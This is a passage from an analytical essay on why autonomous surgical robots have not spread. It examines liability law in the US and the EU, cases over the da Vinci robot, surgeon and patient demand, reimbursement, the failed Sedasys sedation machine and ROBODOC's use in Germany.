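In the United States, a patient injured in robotic surgery has two main kinds of claim. A malpractice claim says that a doctor used less care or skill than a competent doctor in the same field would have, and so caused the injury. A bad result alone isn't enough. The hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees and, in many states, for its own negligence, such as letting an unqualified surgeon operate.

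A patient brings a product liability claim against the maker, and may argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, often by showing that a safer design was practical, or that the maker failed to warn of a risk. Under strict liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. States differ on which claims fall under strict liability.

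The learned intermediary rule also usually lets makers of drugs and medical devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is expected to weigh the risks for each patient and explain them. An autonomous robot's maker could probably still rely on this rule as long as a surgeon recommended the operation and obtained consent. But the rule covers only warnings, so mentioning occasional wrong cuts in the manual would not excuse the maker if a better design could reasonably have prevented them.

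### What courts decided about da Vinci

In June 2005, a surgeon in Pennsylvania began removing Roland Mracek's prostate with a da Vinci robot. Partway through, the robot displayed error messages. The team restarted it several times, and a company representative came to help. The surgeon gave up on the robot, and about 45 minutes passed before conventional laparoscopic equipment was ready. Mracek had heavy bleeding a week later, followed by lasting erectile dysfunction and pain. He sued Intuitive.

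Judge Kelly (2009) ended *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* without a trial. Kelly reasoned that jurors can see for themselves that an unguarded blade on a chicken-cutting machine is dangerous, but they need an expert to tell them whether a surgical robot is defective. Mracek had no expert report. He also had no evidence that the breakdown had caused his injuries, and his urologist had described the operation as "very successful" apart from the erectile dysfunction. On appeal, Judge Barry (2010) upheld the decision because Mracek lacked evidence of causation, in an opinion that does not bind later courts.

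Mracek therefore lost for lack of proof, and neither court held that a surgeon's control protects the maker. But the surgeon's control did help Intuitive, which argued that other causes could explain the harm because the operation had involved "a multitude of medical decisions and judgments made by the surgeon". Kelly agreed. If a robot made those decisions itself, its maker would have fewer other explanations for the harm.

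Fred Taylor's case went further. His surgeon, in Washington State, had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery but only two with da Vinci, both under supervision. Experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 robotic operations to become confident. Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three such operations. His operation, in September 2008, was the surgeon's first unsupervised robotic procedure.

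The surgeon tore Taylor's rectum. Taylor survived respiratory and kidney failure but needed a colostomy bag and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later. The surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice and the hospital all settled, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. A jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon.

In 2017, the Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial, by six votes to three according to the Associated Press (2017). Justice Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, wrote that the company also had to warn the hospital, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The learned intermediary rule did not help Intuitive, since a surgeon's job is to pass warnings to patients, not to the hospital. The court also applied strict liability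 to the warnings, but it allowed jurors to consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a "superseding cause", one that breaks the link between the maker's fault and the injury.

The ruling may have little influence outside Washington. *Expanding Duties, Eroding Protections*, a commentary by the law firm MoFo, calls it an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) describes it as an unwarranted expansion of the law.

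Taylor's surgeon and hospital paid, which fits the liability argument. But Intuitive, the robot's maker, was still in court more than eight years after an operation in which the surgeon had controlled every movement. Intuitive Surgical (2014) also announced a $67 million charge to settle patients' claims, most of them over scissors it had recalled and a protective tip cover it had withdrawn. It based the estimate on negotiations covering about 3,000 claims, which works out at roughly $22,000 each.

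Those claims covered operations from 2004 to 2013. US surgeons used da Vinci about 1.7 million times in that period, so the charge came to about $39 per operation. Intuitive was still defending individual injury lawsuits when it filed its 2025 annual report. The plaintiffs allege design defects, poor training and undisclosed risks, according to the report's legal note, *Commitments and Contingencies*. Intuitive faced lawsuits even though its robots were teleoperated, and it still sold thousands of them. The liability argument therefore works only if claims over an autonomous robot would be much more expensive.

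### A severed bile duct in the United States

Suppose a successor to SRT-H is removing a patient's gallbladder while a surgeon watches. The robot mistakes the common bile duct for the duct it should cut and severs it before the surgeon intervenes. The patient needs major repair surgery and sues the surgeon, the hospital and the robot's maker.

The surgeon may have been negligent in using the robot on a patient with difficult anatomy, approving the wrong duct, or failing to stop the cut. The last claim is weak if no competent surgeon could have reacted in time. The hospital's liability would depend partly on how it had trained and approved the surgeon to supervise the robot.

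To win against the maker, the patient would probably need an expert to show that a practical alternative design would have recognized the duct, or would have paused when the software's confidence was low. This might be easier than it was for Mracek, because the robot's records could include the camera footage and the instructions the software issued. The maker would reply that the surgeon was there to catch mistakes, but a company that relies on a human to catch errors can't easily argue that a missed error was unforeseeable, so a court might not treat the surgeon's lapse as a superseding cause.

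No US appeals court appears to have decided a case like this. It would most likely settle, with the insurers of all three dividing the cost and the maker paying a larger share than it would for a cut the surgeon made from a console.

However, the device's regulatory route could change that result. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the design or labeling of a device with premarket approval from the FDA. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it had held that 510(k) clearance gives no such general protection. If the duct-cutting robot needed premarket approval, its maker might be safer from lawsuits than Intuitive is with da Vinci. The patient could still sue the maker for departing from the approved design, but otherwise might have to recover from the surgeon and hospital or get nothing. Premarket approval is the most expensive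 regulatory route, but it therefore has a large benefit for companies that fear lawsuits.

### The same injury in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which sets the EU's new product liability rules, expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, so a robot sold earlier stays under the old rules. National law still governs surgeons' negligence.

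| Claim against the robot's maker | United States | European Union, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have to prove carelessness? | Often not, but states differ | No |
| Who has to prove the defect? | The patient, usually with an expert | The patient, but a court can presume it |
| Can the surgeon's mistake free the maker? | Yes, if it is a superseding cause | Not if a defect also caused the injury |
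| Does authorization protect the maker? | Largely, with premarket approval; generally not with 510(k) clearance | Not by itself |

The presumptions could help the patient with the severed duct. Chambers' *Defective by Design* lists three situations where courts presume a defect: the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. A court can also presume a defect, or a causal link, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that either is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Mracek's missing expert report might have mattered less under these rules, but he would still have needed some evidence that the breakdown probably caused his injuries.

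Makers of learning robots would also have continuing obligations. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, points out that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. Makers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany is keeping this defense, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

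Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On December 4, Januschewsky found that the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament. Patients in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to rely on its older law, because a directive alone doesn't create obligations between a patient and a private company.

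The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir discussed the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). In late October, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

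The new presumptions come too late to explain why autonomy stalled. Strict liability is old enough to have contributed, since European makers have faced a form of it under a 1985 directive. That directive also prevented them from paying less because a third party had also made a mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can instead protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, by taking the blame despite having had little real control.

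One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish argued that accounts of pilot error gave too little weight to how automation had left the crew unprepared to take over. A more direct legal example came in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company.

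A supervising surgeon could end up in the same position. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* says the surgeon is still ultimately responsible in most cases, and warns that AI decisions could leave a team unsure who is in charge. How unfair it would be to blame the surgeon depends on whether they could have intervened in time.

Elish's idea weakens the argument that liability deterred manufacturers from pursuing autonomy. If courts and juries continue to blame the human, autonomy won't shift most claims to the manufacturer, so companies have less reason to avoid it. But surgeons would have good reason to refuse an autonomous robot if they would be the ones sued for its decisions.

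Experiments give some support to both predictions. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but if both did, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. In the bile duct case, this suggests that a surgeon's failure to stop the robot would reduce the blame placed on its maker.

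The medical experiments concern AI advice, not robots that act. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation about a drug dose. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar advantage.

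In another experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A surgeon who overrode a robot's correct warning might face the same reaction. But participants answered without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating with other jurors, and none of the scenarios involved supervising a robot during surgery.

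### Insurance, contracts and no-fault funds

Critics of the liability argument point out that companies sell many dangerous products and insure themselves against the consequences. Liability for an autonomous robot would also partly replace an existing cost, because surgeons and their insurers already pay for bile duct injuries. If the robot's maker took over that cost, it could charge more for each operation, and surgeons' premiums should eventually fall.

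The price of covering liability depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose, for illustration, that every severed bile duct cost the maker $500,000. At the 0.5% injury rate found among Medicare patients, the maker would need $2,500 per operation to cover its losses. At 0.3%, it would need $1,500. With only SRT-H's eight successes as evidence, an insurer could not rule out a failure rate of 31%. If every failure severed a bile duct, that rate would cost $155,000 per operation. An insurer would probably refuse to cover the robot or charge far too much for a hospital to use it. A lack of evidence about safety may therefore explain much of what looks like fear of liability.

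Companies can accept liability to win customers. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker took responsibility for the software's performance and bought malpractice insurance. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures. The same arrangement could work for a surgical robot with a known failure rate, although a severed duct is more immediately dangerous than a missed diagnosis of eye disease.

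Contracts can also move losses away from a company. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from AI agents with its customers, and that the EU directive doesn't cover lost money. But a maker can't use a contract to escape the directive for bodily injuries.

No-fault compensation goes further by paying injured patients without deciding who was to blame. The United States adopted it for vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven two of the three domestic makers of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine out of the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, as the Supreme Court recounted in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011). Congress created a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose, and limited lawsuits against the makers. A fee on each autonomous operation could pay for a similar fund. The fund would spare patients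 from having to prove a software defect, but makers might have less reason to prevent injuries unless their fees rose with their robots' failure rates.

### How much liability explains

Liability can drive companies out of a market, as it did with vaccines. The evidence there includes named products, manufacturers that left and an estimate of the potential cost. There is no comparable evidence for surgical autonomy. No company appears to have said publicly that it abandoned an autonomous surgical robot because of lawsuits. German patients did sue over ROBODOC, but only after hospitals had adopted it. Executives may have rejected other projects over liability without saying so, since a company has little reason to announce that it feared its product would injure people.

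In New Zealand, a public fund compensates patients for treatment injuries, and they generally can't sue for damages, yet autonomous soft-tissue surgery didn't develop there either. This is only weak evidence against the liability view, because New Zealand is a small market and a company would still design its robot for places where patients can sue.

Liability probably gave makers another reason to leave decisions to the surgeon, especially when they couldn't say how often a robot would fail. It was probably not the main reason, because Intuitive withstood thousands of claims, and premarket approval could have protected an autonomous rival from many similar ones. The supervising surgeon would have had no comparable protection and could have been sued for a cut the robot chose.

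## The view that surgeons and hospitals had little reason to want it

Surgeons could be taken to court over a robot's decisions, which gave them a reason not to want one. According to the demand argument, surgeons and hospitals would have had little use for an autonomous robot even without that risk. It would save nobody's time as long as a surgeon had to stand by, and it would take over work that surgeons had trained nine years or more to do. Companies therefore had few potential customers.

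Surgeons have a strong say in what hospitals buy, since an expensive machine they refuse to use earns nothing. Intuitive wrote in an annual filing that its success depends on educating "hospitals, surgeons, and patients" about da Vinci's results. Teleoperation gives surgeons steadier instruments and a better view, and they still do the operating. If a robot operated autonomously, they would supervise it and get less practice at operating.

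### What surgeons and patients want

There is little direct evidence that surgeons dislike autonomy. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, a 2026 survey, found that surgeons at every level of experience considered AI assistance during operations useful, although few had used it. The paper suggests that limited access is the main reason for the low use. But the survey covered software that helps a surgeon operate, and most earlier surveys covered tasks such as diagnosis. Surgeons who welcome software that highlights the bile duct, for example, could still refuse a robot that cuts tissue on its own.

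Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) asked patients more directly in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewing 50 people who had undergone surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The interviewers first described today's robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development, avoiding the term "AI". They then asked how willing each person would be to have semi-autonomous surgery, on a five-point scale from "not at all willing" to "extremely willing".

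About 56% chose one of the two most willing answers. The share fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (the abstract gives 46%) and to 14% if it made decisions that could cause a disability. Wu's group counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness, so the 56% excludes people who were mildly in favor. Nearly all the patients wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control throughout the operation. Several said the type of surgery mattered, and one woman would accept a robot for an appendix but not for a triple bypass. The participation rate was below 10%, and people curious about robots may have been more likely to agree to an interview.

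A larger survey, *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), found that US adults viewed autonomous surgical robots less favorably than surgeon-controlled or "semiautonomous" ones. The researchers paid 1,221 people 25 cents each to rate statements about the three kinds of robot on a seven-point scale. The survey defined an autonomous robot as one that "operates and performs tasks on its own". Its semiautonomous robot only guides the surgeon, whereas the one Wu's group described can act, so the results for the two robots are not comparable.

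Shen and colleagues conclude that worries about safety and reliability drive these attitudes. That conclusion is weak because people's answers to the questions within each topic were inconsistent. The survey also dates from October 2020, five years before its publication.

Patients don't seem to push hospitals toward robots of any kind. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, a November 2026 survey of 116 patients, about 73% had no preference between otherwise identical operations by trusted surgeons with or without a robot. Only six of the 94 who answered a further question had looked for a surgeon who used robots. *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees*, a 2026 survey of 117 people at an Irish hospital, found that 85.5% would not switch from their own surgeon to one who used a robot.

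Some of these patients may have misunderstood what robots do. In the spine survey, 69% thought a robot could perform most or all of the operation. Answers about a hypothetical robot are also a poor predictor of what a patient would do if a trusted surgeon recommended one. The surveys suggest that many patients would accept some supervised autonomy, but they offer little evidence that autonomy would attract patients to a hospital.

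### How Intuitive earns its money

Intuitive (2026) reported revenue of $10.06 billion for 2025.

| Source of revenue | 2025 revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and accessories | $6.02 billion | 60% |
| Systems, sold or leased | $2.47 billion | 25% |
| Service | $1.57 billion | 16% |

Hospitals have to keep replacing the robot's instruments as they use them, so most of Intuitive's revenue depends on how many operations surgeons perform. Instruments and accessories brought in about $1,900 for each da Vinci operation in 2025. That figure is slightly too high because it includes supplies for Ion, the company's robot for lung biopsies. Some hospitals also pay for the robot itself according to use. Intuitive placed 532 da Vinci systems in the last quarter of 2025, including 150 on usage-based leases.

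A robot that removed a gallbladder by itself would use up about the same instruments as one that a surgeon steered. Intuitive would therefore earn little extra from autonomy unless it could charge more for each operation or autonomy led to more operations. The company wouldn't lose money if a machine did the surgeon's work, so it has no built-in reason to oppose autonomy. If a shortage of surgeons limited its growth, it would have a strong reason to pursue autonomy.

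Intuitive has so far grown quickly without autonomy. It spent $1.31 billion on research and development in 2025 and ended the year with about $9 billion in cash and investments. It could have paid for a large autonomy program, but better consoles and instruments were a safer use of the money.

### Who gets paid for an operation

Medicare, the US government's insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays the hospital and the surgeon separately. According to Intuitive's *Da Vinci Surgical System 2026 U.S. Coding and Reimbursement Guide* (2026), a hospital receives an average of $6,176 for a laparoscopic gallbladder removal if the patient isn't admitted. If the patient is admitted and has no complications, it receives $9,939. Intuitive's *Da Vinci Surgical System 2025 U.S. Coding and Reimbursement Guide* (2025) puts the surgeon's fee at $649.

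Payments for an operation don't change if the surgeon uses a robot. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that doctors use to bill for procedures, and in 2007 it decided that robotic assistance didn't need new ones. A private insurer had created a code for it in 2005, but Medicare doesn't process that code. A hospital that buys a da Vinci has to cover the cost from the same payment it would get for ordinary laparoscopy.

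Nobody can bill for a surgical robot's own work either, because the codes for surgery describe services that doctors and other health professionals provide. If a robot removed a gallbladder under supervision, the hospital would presumably receive its usual $6,176 and the surgeon the usual $649. Payment rules can change, however. In 2021 the association introduced a code for software that, like IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina without a doctor.

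### What autonomy would save

Take one gallbladder removal that occupies the operating room for 90 minutes. Suppose the anesthetist, the nurses and the room together cost $40 a minute, an assumed figure. Rounding the surgeon's fee to $650 and using Intuitive's average of $1,900 for instruments gives these costs:

| | Surgeon | Anesthetist, nurses and room | Instruments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
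| Surgeon at the console | $650 | $3,600 | $1,900 | $6,150 |
| Robot operates, surgeon stands by | $650 | $3,600 | $1,900 | $6,150 |
| The same, but ten minutes slower | $650 | $4,000 | $1,900 | $6,550 |
| One surgeon supervises two rooms | $325 | $3,600 | $1,900 | $5,825 |
| One surgeon supervises four rooms | $163 | $3,600 | $1,900 | $5,663 |

If the surgeon has to stand by, autonomy saves nothing, and a slower robot costs the hospital money. With one surgeon for every n rooms, the saving per operation is

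F(1 − 1/n) − mt

where F is the surgeon's fee, m is the cost of a minute in the room, and t is the number of extra minutes the robot takes. With four rooms, the saving is at most $488, or 8% of the total, and a robot that took 12 minutes longer would wipe it out. SRT-H was slower than an expert surgeon, although a later version might well be faster.

The real saving would probably be smaller. The surgeon's fee also covers follow-up visits, which would take just as long if the surgeon supervised several rooms. The table also leaves out the cost of the autonomy software and of insuring the maker. For a robot that injured the bile duct in 0.3% of operations, the illustrative liability cost of $1,500 per operation is more than twice the surgeon's whole fee.

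Having each surgeon supervise several rooms would be worth more to a hospital with too few surgeons, because the benefit would come mostly from extra operations rather than the small saving on each surgeon's fee. If a surgeon could complete eight outpatient gallbladder removals a day instead of four, Medicare would pay the hospital about $24,700 more per day. The hospital would need a second robot, more nurses and anesthetists, and enough patients, but it could treat people who would otherwise wait.

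One surgeon can supervise several rooms only if the robots rarely need help at the same time. If each of three robots needs the surgeon's full attention for 10% of an operation, at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 3% of the time. If each needs it for 30% of the operation, the overlap rises to 22%. The kidney robot's supervisor had to approve every plan before the robot cut, which is too much involvement for one person to cover several rooms.

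Medicare lets one anesthesiologist direct up to four nurse anesthetists at once and pays the doctor half the usual fee for each case. On those terms, a surgeon supervising four autonomous robots as they removed gallbladders would earn about $1,300 in the time that one operation now brings in $650. Some surgeons might therefore welcome autonomy if the payment rules let them earn more from it. Medicare is stricter with surgeons who supervise trainees, though, and doesn't pay them for two operations whose critical parts overlap.

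### Sedasys

An automated machine for sedating patients reached American hospitals, and it threatened a well-paid group of doctors much as an autonomous surgical robot would. Its failure can help separate the effect of professional resistance from that of weak economics.

Patients having a colonoscopy often receive a sedative. A nurse can give midazolam and fentanyl under the direction of the gastroenterologist performing the procedure. An anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist can instead give propofol, which wears off faster but can stop a patient's breathing. Johnson & Johnson designed Sedasys to let the gastroenterologist's team give propofol without an anesthesia professional in the room.

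The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how Sedasys worked. The medical team entered a dose rate. Sedasys calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. It tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also checked the patient's responsiveness by making a sound or vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze in response.

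If the patient's oxygen saturation fell to 92%, Sedasys paused the drug, then resumed at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell dangerously low, Sedasys stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The machine could lower the dose by itself, but only a person could raise it, and that person had to wait three minutes between increases.

The FDA's outside advisers recommended approving Sedasys in May 2009, but the agency rejected it the following year, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. The society had objected that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia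 Device*. These concerns about propofol were reasonable, although the society's members also stood to lose work.

Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the FDA granted Sedasys premarket approval in May 2013. As approval began to look inevitable, anesthesiologists stopped trying to block the machine and lobbied for restrictive guidelines, according to Popular Science's *Meet The Machine That Could Replace Anesthesiologists*. The FDA limited Sedasys to light or moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach. It also required an anesthesia professional to be available in case of emergency. Paul Bruggeman, who ran the Sedasys business, called the narrow approval "comforting to anesthesiologists" in an interview, according to the New Pittsburgh Courier (2015).

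Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, with four facilities in the initial rollout, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. The company didn't publish sales figures, but an insider told the Wall Street Journal that interest had never met expectations, according to AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys*. Johnson & Johnson was also cutting jobs and restructuring its device business at the time.

### Why Sedasys failed

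Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesia professional. But the facility that paid for Sedasys didn't receive most of the saving.

| Method of sedation | Separate fee that the insurer pays | What the facility pays from its fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse gives midazolam and fentanyl | None | Drugs and supplies |
| Anesthesia professional gives propofol | $600 to $2,000 | Drugs and supplies |
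| Sedasys gives propofol | None | $150 to $200 |

An insurer usually paid the facility and the gastroenterologist a fixed amount for a colonoscopy and paid an anesthesia professional separately. If a facility replaced that professional with Sedasys, the insurer saved the separate fee, but the facility had to pay for Sedasys without any added income. HealthLeaders cites estimates that anesthesia services were involved in about 14% of procedures in 2003 and close to 50% in 2013, so about half of colonoscopies still had no anesthesia professional to replace. For those, Sedasys was more expensive than the usual drugs.

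Many patients had no reason to ask for the cheaper option either. From January 2015, Medicare patients paid nothing for anesthesia during a screening colonoscopy, according to Coronis Health, a medical billing company.

Sedasys also had clinical drawbacks. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, wrote that its dosing schedule was too slow for clinics with rapid patient turnover, and that moderate sedation didn't satisfy patients or doctors. Both are anesthesiologists, but they also acknowledged that Sedasys had caused fewer adverse events than the usual drugs and had satisfied patients and clinicians more.

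NCSES's *Case study*, a summary by the US government's science statistics agency, attributes the failure to "no market demand" and lists the anesthesiologists' opposition under that heading. The anesthesiologists contributed to the delay and probably to the restrictions. The requirement for an anesthesia professional nearby was especially damaging because it ruled out clinics without one, which might have gained the most from the machine.

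The hospitals that had already accepted Sedasys give better evidence about its economics. At Loma Linda University Medical Center in California, doctors first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient but later limited it to those who were hard to sedate with the usual drugs, because it raised the cost of each case and took longer to set up. Michael Volk, the hospital's head of gastroenterology, said that others might adopt the machine if Medicare changed how it paid for anesthesia. But Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency. Its head of gastroenterology said the company had described the withdrawal as "driven purely by economics".

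The weak business case was probably a more direct cause than professional resistance, which made it worse. Without the restrictions, more patients would have qualified, but each facility would still have paid for a saving that went to the insurer. The two causes also overlap because doctors' organizations influence the payment rules. The American Medical Association, for example, maintains the billing codes.

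Sedasys had a stronger business case than an autonomous surgical robot has today, because it could remove an expensive professional from the room, while the robot still needs a surgeon standing by.

### Surgeons did adopt da Vinci

Critics of the demand argument can point to Intuitive's da Vinci robot, which surgeons and hospitals adopted enthusiastically even though it was expensive, took time to learn, and brought no extra payment from Medicare. By the third quarter of 2026, surgeons were performing more than 10,000 procedures a day with Intuitive's robots, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026).

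This happened even though the evidence of benefit was disputed. Wu's group cites reviews that found less blood loss, shorter hospital stays and fewer complications with robotic surgery. But randomized trials have been less encouraging. Jayne and colleagues published ROLARR, a trial of 471 rectal cancer patients, in 2017. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in about 8% of robotic operations and 12% of laparoscopic ones, a difference that could have been due to chance.

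The growth of da Vinci shows that surgeons don't resist machines as such. It also shows that hospitals will buy a robot without a separate payment for it, which weakens any explanation based on payment rules alone. Hospitals may have bought da Vinci to attract surgeons and patients, or because shorter stays save them money when their payment is fixed. Thomas, Baunacke and colleagues, in *Expectations of and willingness to pay for robotic‐assisted surgery*, found that members of the public would, within limits, wait longer or pay extra for surgeon-controlled robotic surgery. The respondents were visiting an exhibition about it, so they were probably more interested than most.

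However, da Vinci left the surgeon in charge and made difficult keyhole operations easier, so the demand argument would also predict its success. An autonomous version would have to offer a hospital more than the da Vinci it already owns, such as fewer injuries or more operations per surgeon. No experiment has yet shown either in patients. Nordqvist points out that hospitals can buy software that improves the surgeon's view or reduces a particular kind of error without waiting for a robot that operates independently.

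### Where surgeons are scarce

The demand argument is weakest where no surgeon is available to supervise. Patients who can't otherwise get an operation may go untreated without an autonomous robot, so even one somewhat worse than a good surgeon could be valuable. Medtech Insight's *Expert Panel On Surgical Robotics Expects Autonomous Systems To Democratize Surgery* reported in 2025 that industry experts saw autonomy as a way to spread surgery across the world, though they expected it to develop gradually.

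The places with the greatest need can least afford to develop an autonomous surgical robot. *Are Hospitals Ready for AI-Powered Surgical Robots?* (Singh, 2026) cites a review in which high-income countries produced 68.8% of research on robotic surgery. Places without surgeons often also lack anesthetists, nurses and maintenance staff, and the robot would replace none of them. They would also need a more capable machine than a rich hospital would, because nobody on site could take over if it failed. A surgeon operating remotely might help them sooner, if the connection were reliable and someone on site could handle an emergency.

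The US military is an unusual customer because it has plenty of money and sometimes no surgeon within reach. It funded the Trauma Pod and is now paying for research on robots that find and stop bleeding. Commercial companies sold to hospitals that already employed surgeons, and a robot that still needed a surgeon in the room offered those hospitals very little.

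## What happened where robots could already cut on their own

Hospitals could buy an autonomous robot for one kind of surgery as early as 1994. German surgeons used a robot called ROBODOC to mill the thighbones of about 10,000 patients, but gave it up ten years later even though it cut bone more accurately than a surgeon could. Other autonomous machines, such as the lasers that reshape the cornea, became routine.

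### How ROBODOC worked

An artificial hip has a metal stem that sits inside the thighbone. In the early 1990s, American surgeons fitted about a third of these stems without cement, relying on bone to grow into their porous surface. To make room for the stem, they hammered a toothed tool called a broach 8 to 10 inches down the bone, which could leave gaps. Howard Paul, a veterinary surgeon, and William Bargar, an orthopedic surgeon, wanted a robot to cut a closer-fitting cavity. Ropp's *Robots in the Operating Room* quotes Bargar's hypothesis that with more precise surgery "the outcome would be better".

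About a week before the operation, the surgeon put three titanium pins in the patient's thighbone, and the patient had a CT scan. At a workstation called ORTHODOC, the surgeon chose an implant and positioned it in a three-dimensional image of the bone. In the operating room, the surgeon opened the hip, cut off the top of the thighbone and clamped the bone still. The team then registered the robot by aligning it with the pins, and the surgeon pressed the start button.

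*Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007) reports that the robot milled the cavity in about 20 minutes with a water-cooled cutter spinning at 70,000 revolutions a minute. The surgeon watched on a monitor and could interrupt the milling. Afterward, the surgeon fitted the stem, prepared the hip socket by hand and closed the wound, so ROBODOC worked by itself for only a small part of the operation. A later version, DigiMatch, needed no pins because it matched points on the bone's surface to the scan.

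### The American trials

The FDA allowed ten trial operations at Sutter General Hospital in Sacramento. The first, on November 7, 1992, was on a 64-year-old man with osteoarthritis and took nearly six hours, about twice as long as usual. The tenth, three months later, took two hours and 40 minutes, about the same as surgery by hand.

Ropp reports that ROBODOC was a Class III device and needed premarket approval. Mark Melkerson, then acting chief of the FDA's orthopedic devices branch, pointed out that the robot cut patients without direct human control of the tool. Theodore Stevens, an FDA engineer, said that built-in safeguards kept the cutter inside the bone and away from soft tissue.

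A larger American trial ran from 1994 to 1996. The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) by Integrated Surgical Systems, ROBODOC's maker, reports that the robot and manual groups had equivalent Harris hip scores, which combine pain, movement and everyday function. A review, *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty*, describes similar results from an early comparison, in which the robot gave a better fit on X-rays but no better function. The robotic operations took longer and caused more blood loss, but three patients in the manual group fractured a thighbone, compared with none in the robot group.

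The surgery was more precise, but the patients did not walk better, so these results supported only one of the two parts of Bargar's hypothesis. The FDA had questions about the first trial, so Integrated Surgical Systems began another in December 2000, this time using DigiMatch. In its annual report for 2000, *Form 10-KSB* (2001), the company said it would use the new data to ask the FDA to move ROBODOC to Class II, which could open the 510(k) route. *ROBODOC advances*, a short history of the approval, reports that the FDA agreed in 2002 but that the company no longer had enough money to finish the process.

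### Ten years in Germany

Germany did not require clinical trials before a hospital could use a machine like ROBODOC. The accident hospital in Frankfurt bought one in May 1994 for more than a million marks, or about €511,000. Over the next decade, the hospital used it in 4,931 operations, roughly half the German total.

Television and newspapers praised ROBODOC, and Caetano da Rosa thinks the coverage may have pressured other hospitals to buy one. The Frankfurt hospital's website assured patients that there were no complications specific to the robot. Erna-Maria Götz chose ROBODOC after watching a television program in 1997. The operation left her with permanent muscle wasting and a limp, and reduced her walking ability by 80%.

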